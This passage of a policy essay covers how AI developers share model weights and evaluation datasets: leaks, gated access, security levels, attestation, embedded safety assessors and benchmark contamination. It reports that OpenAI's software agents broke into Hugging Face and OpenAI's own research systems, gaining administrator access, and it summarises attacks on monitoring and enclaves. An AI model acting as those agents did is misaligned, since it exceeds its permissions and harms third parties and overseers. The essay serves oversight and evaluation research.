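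Sharing a host can therefore reduce the risk if the host is very secure and replaces 50 weaker ones. But each laboratory usually also has its own staff, laptops and passwords, and the host adds to the risk from those. The host's share of the total risk is small when the laboratories are careless but can reach half when they are careful, and more training for the laboratories' staff won't reduce the risk from the host.

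A shared weakness can also make the developer's estimate wrong for every laboratory. If a flaw in software they all use raises the true risk to 3% per laboratory, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 78%.

AI developers already share suppliers of this kind. According to a headline carried with ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, "misconfigurations" at the testing firm Irregular led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that had judged these three companies separately would have missed that they shared a supplier.

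### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights for non-commercial research and decided on applications case by case. Researchers in academia, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply.

A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass it on to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The company asked websites to remove copies, but by then it couldn't know who had one.

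Others quickly built on the models. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. Three days later a Stanford team announced that it had trained the same model to follow instructions for less than $600. The leak meant that anyone could work with the models without applying to Meta, but it didn't cause all of this work, since researchers could still apply for access.

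Meta has never publicly identified the leaker. The leaker may have been an approved researcher who broke a promise, an impostor, or a thief who found a poorly protected copy. The leak came much sooner than the 1% figure above would suggest. At that rate, Meta would have needed about 3,600 recipients for a 50% chance of a leak within a week. Either Meta had approved a great many people or the average annual risk of a leak per recipient was far above 1%.

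The consequences of the LLaMA leak were fairly mild because the model was not very dangerous. In July 2023, Meta let almost anyone download the model's successor, Llama 2. A leak of GPT-6 Cyber's weights would be more serious, and the LLaMA case gives no reason to expect that removing links would contain it.

### Gated downloads on Hugging Face

Many developers distribute weights through Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. Anyone can download most of its models, but an uploader can "gate" a model so that users have to request access first.

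The applicant logs in to Hugging Face, agrees to share her username and e-mail address with the uploader, and fills in whatever else the uploader asks for. For several Llama models, Meta has asked for a name, date of birth, country, affiliation, job title and agreement to its licence. By default, Hugging Face grants access automatically as soon as she submits the form, but the uploader can choose to review each request by hand. The approval applies to her personal account, and she can then download the files with an access token.

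Hugging Face checks that a user requesting a model's weights controls the e-mail address they give. Everything else on the form is self-declared, even when someone at the developer reads it before clicking "accept". Hugging Face doesn't routinely compare the user's name with a passport, ask their employer about them or inspect the computer that will store the weights. An uploader could do all of this during a manual review.

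A university login would be better evidence. If Hugging Face accepted assertions from university federations, an uploader could at least confirm that an applicant who claims to work at a university has an account there.

The uploader can withdraw approval later, but this stops only new downloads. Meta's licence allows people to redistribute Llama models under the same terms, and other users have posted copies with no gate. For these models, the gate records who accepted the licence and gives the developer some idea of who is downloading them, but it can't keep the weights from anyone who wants them.

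Uploaders who keep weights private on such a site also depend on the site's security, because vetting applicants does not stop an attacker who breaks into the host directly. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's governance, recounts that the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories.

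### RAND's five security levels

A developer that wants to judge how well a recipient protects weights needs some scale. The one in widest use comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should usually defeat:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of their effort |
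|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states' routine operations | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

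RAND also suggests measures for each level, which at the lower levels include ordinary good practice such as multi-factor login. At higher levels, a developer keeps the weights on a few closely guarded systems, lets very few people read them and hardens every program that accesses them. Nevo and colleagues thought the top level would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

Limiting how fast data can leave the developer's network is a useful defence against theft because weight files are so large. If the weights fill a terabyte and the network lets out only a megabyte per second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy them, which gives security staff time to notice. A model's answers are much smaller, so ordinary users barely notice the limit. Anthropic described controls of this type when it tightened its security in May 2025. The limit no longer protects the weights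 once the developer sends a laboratory the whole file.

Others have built on the scale. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 recommended a RAND level for each dangerous ability a model might reach. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI would have committed signatories to SL3, but the final version, published in July 2025, describes the attackers in words instead. The SL5 Task Force has been working out technical requirements for the top level.

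A recipient's security level matters as much as the developer's. If a developer at SL3 sends a copy of its weights to a university laboratory at SL1, a thief only needs to defeat SL1 security. Few university laboratories could expect to hold off ten experts for several months.

### Who checks a claimed level

Nobody appears to certify developers or hosts against RAND's levels, and no public report by an independent assessor confirms that any developer or host has reached a particular level. A company's claim to meet SL3 is therefore a self-declaration. Many developers and cloud companies hold certificates under general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. These show that an auditor has examined how a company manages its security, but not whether the company could keep out a criminal group with a million dollars and several months.

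A company's claim to meet a security level is also hard to test. An assessor can check whether the company has taken RAND's suggested measures, but testing the claim itself requires attacking the system with resources comparable to those of the attackers the level is meant to stop. A test at SL3 might need ten experts for several months, and only a government could run one at SL5.

Outsiders have tested some related defences on a smaller scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had one employee attack part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for three weeks. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. An attack by one or two people over three weeks is closest in effort to those covered by RAND's SL2.

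According to Not For Private Gain, the agents in the July attack also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure and gained administrator access to internal systems. This makes it harder to accept any statement OpenAI might make about its defences against insiders without verifying it. Because the agents started inside the company, the attack doesn't show how well OpenAI would withstand an outside thief.

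### Hosted research access and on-site work

If a recipient's security is unverified, the developer can keep the weights on its own machines and give researchers unusually deep access through an interface. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI provided access to the final model, to a version without its usual safeguards, and to the model's raw chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning that users don't normally see in full). It also answered questions about its key safety claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described such assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims or add evidence to them.

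METR had to trust that OpenAI would release the same model it provided through the interface, and that OpenAI's answers were true. OpenAI had to trust METR with a model that had no safeguards, although OpenAI could watch the requests and cut them off. It also had to trust METR's security. Attackers stole one of METR's keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, and it deserves some credit for publishing the incidents.

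The public had to trust both organisations. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, so readers know that OpenAI could have changed the text, but they don't know whether it did.

On-site work allows access to more sensitive material. The researcher works in the developer's office on its computers, so the files stay in the building. The developer can block downloads, record what she opens and search for hidden copies. It still has to trust her not to photograph a screen or describe a training method to a competitor. She also has to trust the developer to show her the relevant records, because she can't find files that it has left off the machine.

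### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing offers a compromise. The researcher's university can run the weights on its own computer without being able to read them. The weights arrive encrypted, and a chip unlocks them only inside a secure enclave, the kind of protected area that kept test questions from Anthropic in its trial with the UK AI Safety Institute. Before the developer sends the key, it needs evidence that the university is running the agreed software. Remote attestation provides it:

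1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes the information needed to check its signatures.
2. The computer loads the agreed software into the protected area, and the chip computes a fingerprint of that software.
3. The developer sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the number, the fingerprint and a new public key whose private half never leaves the protected area.
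4. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
5. If everything matches, the developer uses the new public key to encrypt the key to the weights. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt it.

A university official who attests that a computer is secure may be mistaken or lying. The chip's report is much better evidence, but only about which software the machine has loaded. If that software has a bug that lets users read the weights, its fingerprint will still match. So someone competent has to review the software, and both sides have to trust the review.

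Both sides also have to trust the chip maker, and the chip has to withstand attacks by whoever owns the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems and to forge attestation reports, and showed that this could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a university that hosts the weights has. Sharing weights this way is therefore safer when a third party guards the machines, but the developer then has to trust that party too.

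Baker and colleagues consider the harder case where rival states use such chips to check one another's AI work. They say the approach could give an exceptionally clear view of what chips are doing, but that technical problems remain unsolved and the parties don't trust the suppliers. States might have to replace insecure chips. Baker and colleagues want openly published, heavily reviewed chip designs, and a way to check that a finished chip matches its design. They expect that, without substantial progress, a determined party could get around the controls.

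A university laboratory is less determined than a state, so confidential computing could already be worthwhile there as an extra barrier.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Most of these controls protect a developer from outsiders. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also began admitting outsiders to check the companies' own claims and decide whether to believe them.

On 16 November, two months after Altman's promise of employee-level access, the company announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

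| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors | Relevant code and data, training results, unfinished versions of models, some staff | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour, monitoring records | One training run |
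| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and alignment refers to whether a model does what its developer intends.

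Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information from them on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because they look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from them, and Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

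Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves each team member and pays for computing, but Transluce accepts no fee. If OpenAI refuses a request for access, Transluce will say so in its report. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

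This openness about limits helps readers, because if they know that OpenAI refused to share a file, they can treat the related conclusion with caution. In the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to approve the whole published text.

### Narrow scope and chosen staff

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects to the scope of these agreements, because none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. thezvi also writes that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed. A broader METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement on scope.

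Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's power to approve team members and choose which employees some assessors may meet. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but Apollo's and Transluce's published terms support much of the complaint.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Huo that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may well deter an employee with a complaint about managers from contacting the team.

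The list matters because it affects the chance that assessors will interview someone who knows about a hidden problem. Suppose that 20 of a company's 1,000 employees know about one. If assessors interviewed 30 employees picked at random, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one of them knew. If the company picks the 30, it can reduce that chance to zero. Baker and colleagues list staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among the few verification methods that don't need new technology, but these methods work much less well if the company chooses the witnesses.

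Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. So part of an independent check may depend on the company's own attestation. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to give one.

Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also criticised the programme. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. According to thezvi, OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed the three over information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. Former employees may resent the company, but they know how it treats outside investigators. The dismissals, justified or not, could discourage current staff from speaking freely.

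OpenAI replied that the industry doesn't have standards for embedded assessments yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told Huo that assessors can ask to meet employees who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for assessing its safety claims.

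The assessors will see training records and unreleased models that outsiders have rarely seen, and six people may be able to answer only a narrow question in four months. But OpenAI promised something broader, and it has had a large influence on the rules. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published seven principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication.

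The limits may already be affecting the work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definite finding. This is a single report that relies partly on people who had criticised the programme from the start, so Apollo's own account will be better evidence.

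### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic went further with one assessor, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

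Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. OpenAI, by contrast, has a list of approved employees. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. To reduce that risk, METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

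Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is in the top tier, and other evaluators get less access. Those in the lowest tier work on narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's terms for METR are clearly better than OpenAI's terms for its four assessors, but SecureBio has less freedom to publish than Transluce.

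Six assessors can't read everything a frontier developer produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up and that some problems will go unreviewed. He notes that Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but that banks get much larger teams.

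The investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests that he is right about the workload. Its three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reported that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Both developers also choose their own assessors, and Reuters reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. In Gujarat, auditors became far more truthful after researchers changed who chose and paid them. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI, but it needs OpenAI's permission to return in early 2027 for the longer assessment that both intend. An assessor that embarrasses a developer could lose the access its work depends on, unless someone other than the developer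 decides who gets access.

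## Sharing evaluation datasets

A researcher who wants to check the cybersecurity score a developer reports for a model needs the test questions as well as the model. The questions are much smaller than the model's weights. Stolen weights still work for their owner, but a leaked test becomes less useful once models have trained on it, even if nobody intended them to.

Suppose a model can answer 40% of a test's questions by its own ability, and has also memorised a fifth of them from a leaked copy. It gets all the memorised questions right and 40% of the rest:

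0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40% = 52%.

Leaked test questions can lift a model above a more capable rival. Memorising 20% of the answers would raise a model with 10% ability to 28%, but one with 90% ability only to 92%, so contamination helps weak models most. Anyone who knew the memorised share could correct the score, but outsiders rarely know it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite experiments in which the inflation grew with both the amount of leaked material and the size of the model.

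Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is when the test measures dangerous skills, and safer than it is when the test measures whether it refuses harmful requests. In the second case, the model may have learned to refuse the particular requests in the test and still answer reworded ones.

Leaks of hazardous tests can also spread dangerous information. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain correct answers about how to do it. The questions alone could show a reader which steps experts consider difficult. The owner can replace contaminated questions, but can't take back information that people have already read.

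### Four ways to share a test

| Arrangement | What the developer receives | What others have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Public release with a canary string | Questions and answers | Developers look for the marker and leave the file out of training, and nobody reposts the questions without it |
| Gated download under terms | Questions and answers, after registering | Everyone who registers is honest about who they are and keeps to the terms |
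| Private set that its owner runs | Usually the questions, during the test | The owner tests fairly, and the developer doesn't keep the questions |
| Set kept back even from the sponsor | Nothing before the test, or the questions without the answers | The owner really withholds it, whatever the sponsor pays for |

A canary string is a long random code that dataset creators put in their files to ask developers to exclude those files from training. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, its training data almost certainly included text containing the code, because the rest is too long and random to guess.

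Developers can overlook a canary. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, included one, but OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. Canaries also get separated from the questions they protect, because someone who discusses a question on a forum or translates it will probably not copy the canary as well. A model may also have learned the canary from an article about canaries, without having been trained on the questions.

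Terms of use add a legal promise, but a gated download usually checks little more than an e-mail address. Owners who want better protection have to keep the questions private and run the test themselves.

### Questions sent through an interface

Owners of private tests usually send their questions to a model over the internet. Encryption protects the questions in transit, but the developer still receives them in plain text, as Trask and colleagues point out. The owner keeps the answer key, but a developer that wanted to cheat could pay experts to write a new one.

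Testers ask the developer to promise zero data retention. If the developer keeps that promise, the test questions can't later be used for training or stolen from its servers. But the tester can't inspect the developer's logs, and an engineer might turn on extra logging to fix a fault and forget to turn it off. A tester should ask about retention and training separately, because a developer that promises not to train on the questions may still store them.

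Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), who work at Google, write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that no-logging rules and contracts have long kept outsiders' test questions confidential. Trask and colleagues, many of them also at Google, warn that the same measures could fail to prevent accidental leaks into training. Both statements may be true, but neither comes with evidence that an outsider could check.

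In June 2026 a change in Anthropic's data retention rules stopped a test. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company began on 9 June to keep all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for misuse. *Covered Models* adds that it could keep them longer for a safety investigation or to meet a legal duty. However, the company promised in *API and data retention* never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission.

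That wasn't enough for the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests abstract reasoning, which declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the retention requirement in September, less than three months after the models' launch, following objections from business customers.

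Testers who did use Fable 5 could not always tell which model had answered. Anthropic's filters intercepted questions about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. In the company's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then answered them, and Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. The testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the intercepted ones, and at 56% when refusals counted as failures.

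### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over who could see a test concerns FrontierMath, a set of original and very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI published in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

In a new version of its paper, also dated 20 December, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the test (bruce, *bruce's Shortform*, Effective Altruism Forum). Most outsiders learned about OpenAI's role only in January, when an online post drew attention to it.

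Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of problems kept back for independent checks. Epoch AI remained free to test any model and publish the results.

Epoch AI's contract prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around o3's launch. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) that the organization should have negotiated harder, and that "our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work." The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret. According to a post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most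 of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

OpenAI promised not to train on the FrontierMath problems, but only verbally. Besiroglu disclosed this in a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, where he also said OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. An unwritten promise is harder to enforce, and outsiders can't check what it covers.

The wording matters because a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. If it tests 27 equally good versions of a model, luck typically moves each score by about one point, and it publishes the best result, that score will be about two points too high on average. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) confirmed from the original study that Meta tested 27 private versions on a public ranking site before it released Llama 4. An OpenAI employee denied any such use of FrontierMath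 and wrote that the company hadn't used it to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

The holdout set was also weaker than it first sounded. Besiroglu described it as a safeguard in January, but bruce pointed to a post in which Besiroglu's colleague Elliot Glazer said it didn't exist yet. Epoch AI then planned to give OpenAI the 50 holdout problems without their solutions. Withholding the solutions protects against careless training on the answers, but a determined developer could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. At 20 hours each, that would take 1,000 hours, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily afford.

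There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested the model and it scored about 10%, well below the 25% OpenAI had announced in December. But Epoch AI used a different version of the problem set, and OpenAI may have given the model more computing time in its own test, so the gap doesn't show that anyone cheated.

Since then, Epoch AI's policy has been to disclose the arrangement and withhold some problems from OpenAI. In 2026, its data at Our World in Data still carried a note that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the test. Readers can now discount the score, which they couldn't do in December 2024. OpenAI still has access to the rest of the problems, so anyone comparing its models with a rival's should look at the holdout results separately.

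### ARC Prize's two hidden sets

ARC Prize has stricter rules for its sponsors, who include AI developers. Under its testing policy, sponsors get no privileged access to hidden tasks and can't delay or edit results. ARC Prize lists its donors publicly, and three outside academics review the policy, though not every result.

ARC Prize keeps two hidden sets for its ARC-AGI-2 test, each with 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It sends the semi-private set to commercial models through their interfaces. It requires every provider to promise zero data retention but acknowledges that the tasks may still leak over time, so it calls the set only "semi-private".

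Very few people receive the private set, which determines the winners of the foundation's prize competition. Contestants upload their programs to Kaggle, a website for data science contests, where the programs run without internet access, so the contestants never see the questions. But the leading developers won't upload their best models to Kaggle, so this method can't measure the systems that most people want to compare.

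A score counts as verified only if ARC Prize ran the test itself on hidden tasks. ARC Prize generally requires providers of commercial models to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many customers has less reason to build a model that is good only at puzzles. It spends at most $10,000 on a run and publishes the result within 30 days of the model's release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already public.

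Independent programmers have to publish their whole solution. ARC Prize reads the code to make sure it doesn't record the tasks or send them to unknown services, then runs it on hidden "semi-private" tasks instead of the public ones. The public and semi-private scores must be within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

Comparing a program's scores on public and semi-private tasks can expose tuning to the public ones. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that a winning program from an earlier competition scored 39% on public tasks but only 17% on semi-private ones. Another entry scored 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones. The public tasks in that version were easier, which probably explains some of the first program's drop, but 22 points seems too large a drop to be explained by difficulty alone.

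The 3-point limit may be too tight. If a program had a 50% chance of solving each task, its scores on two sets of 120 would differ by more than 3 points about two times in three by chance. ARC Prize matches the difficulty of the two sets, which should reduce the differences somewhat, but the limit could still reject honest work.

ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of a leak. If models start to do almost as well on the semi-private tasks as on the public ones, they may have trained on both. But they may also have become better at the puzzles, since a model that could solve every task without having trained on it would show no gap.

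It releases a new version of the test roughly every year, which is probably its simplest and best protection. A leaked task is then useful for only a limited time, whether or not the developers kept their promises. The drawback is that someone has to write hundreds of new tasks and try them out on people.

### SWE-bench Verified

Public tests can contaminate a model's training data without anyone breaking a promise. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. In each one, the model has to fix a bug, and automated tests check the fix. The projects, including the fixes that human programmers made, are on the public web, where AI developers collect much of their training data.

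On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create in 2024. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs, even though three experts had reviewed each problem before publication.

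OpenAI also found contamination. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. This is strong evidence that the models had seen those tasks, because programmers who solve a problem independently rarely write identical code.

The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts a repair only when it uses a function name that the problem never mentions, a capable model working from the description will usually fail, while one that remembers the original repair will pass. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tests without remembering the repairs, the highest possible score without memorization would be about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so any further progress could easily have come from memory.

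OpenAI had a commercial interest in discrediting a test on which its rivals also did well, but it admitted that its own models were contaminated. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead and then audited that too. In July, its *Separating signal from noise* estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken. Neither audit establishes how many points any one model gained from contamination, because that would require knowing how the model would have done without the leaked tasks.

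### What contamination tests can detect

Reproducing a repair word for word is only the most obvious sign of contamination. Testers have several other ways to look for it:

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the questions | The training data | Paraphrases and translations |
| Ask the model to finish a question, a known answer or a canary string | Ordinary access | Material that the model learned but doesn't repeat exactly |
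| Compare the published order of the questions with random orders | The probabilities that the model gives to a text | Questions that the developer shuffled or reworded |
| Compare scores on exposed and fresh questions | Fresh questions of the same difficulty | Small gains, especially on short tests |

The third method tests whether a model was trained on a file of questions. It relies on the order of the questions being arbitrary, as it usually is. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the file in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking as the most probable. Commercial interfaces often don't provide the probabilities needed for this.

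Comparing scores requires only ordinary access, but it takes many questions. The model at the start of this section scored 52% on leaked questions and 40% on fresh ones. If the tester has 250 leaked questions and 50 fresh ones, roughly the proportions planned for FrontierMath, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 15 points. A real gap of 12 points would therefore be statistically significant only about a third of the time. To detect it four times out of five, the tester would need about 270 questions in each set. Writing 220 more problems that take an expert days to solve would be very expensive.

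Contamination tests also raise false alarms. With a 5% false-positive rate, a tester who examines 31 clean models should expect to flag one or two of them wrongly. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 31 models that, in their reading, found strong evidence of leaked tests in about half. If that reading is right, chance could not explain the result. However, MINT Research notes that the study's abstract mentions only "substantial instances", without giving a fraction.

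Even a clear positive result rarely proves that a developer broke a promise. The questions may have come from a website that copied them, a contractor who sold training material or a user who pasted them into a chat. Testing the finished model can't show which source was responsible. Finding the source would require searching the developer's training data and records, which outsiders seldom get to do. FrontierMath's testers would face the same difficulty if they found a suspicious gap.

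A negative result proves even less, because a developer could hide its use of a test by having another model reword every question before training. The four methods are therefore most useful for deciding when to replace a test. The owner can only keep a developer from using the questions by preventing it from reading them.

### Testing without showing the questions

Bucknall and colleagues argued in 2025 that existing ways of testing private models protected the evaluator's secrets especially poorly. A secure enclave could fix this. Trask and colleagues describe how to run an evaluation in one with PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined:

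1. One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented computer. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. Both sides use remote attestation to check which software is running.
3. If necessary, each side supplies a fake model or fake questions, so that the other can write code that will work with the real ones.
4. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted.
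5. Each side reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs it only after both have approved.
6. The enclave sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and then shuts down.

The review in step five is difficult because each side's code may also be secret. A developer doesn't want to reveal exactly how its model works, but hidden code could copy the questions and send them out. PySyft's designers address this with a list of permitted operations, such as adding or multiplying numbers, that can't send data anywhere. The developer may hide parts of its code if a program confirms that they use only permitted operations.

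The 2024 trial that OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2 and only five rows of biology data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes on a joint call, including 71 seconds of computing time.

In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing non-profit led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, that no model had processed before. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,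 frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

AVERI decrypted and graded the responses itself and gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research. AVERI published no safety score, so the pilot gave the public evidence that two organisations could agree to use the method, but no information about how safe the model was. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

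The published account describes several weaknesses. Google's engineers didn't have time to rewrite all of the model's code to use only open operations, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither read nor check against the list. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm that it matched. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

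These weaknesses matter more because Google owned the cloud and was also the developer from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions. Trask and colleagues say users can rely on an enclave if they believe the cloud company and the chip maker won't conspire against them. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, though it was much better protected than it would have been with an ordinary interface. A neutral cloud company would separate the two roles, as Microsoft's cloud did in the 2024 trial, but Google would then have to put its weights on a competitor's machines.

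Enclave software can also have faults that neither side knows about. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists 28 problems in a system Meta built so that it could summarise WhatsApp messages inside enclaves without being able to read them. Eight were serious enough that attackers might have got around the privacy protection. Meta has far more security engineers than most evaluators, so a university that set up its own enclave should expect to make mistakes too.

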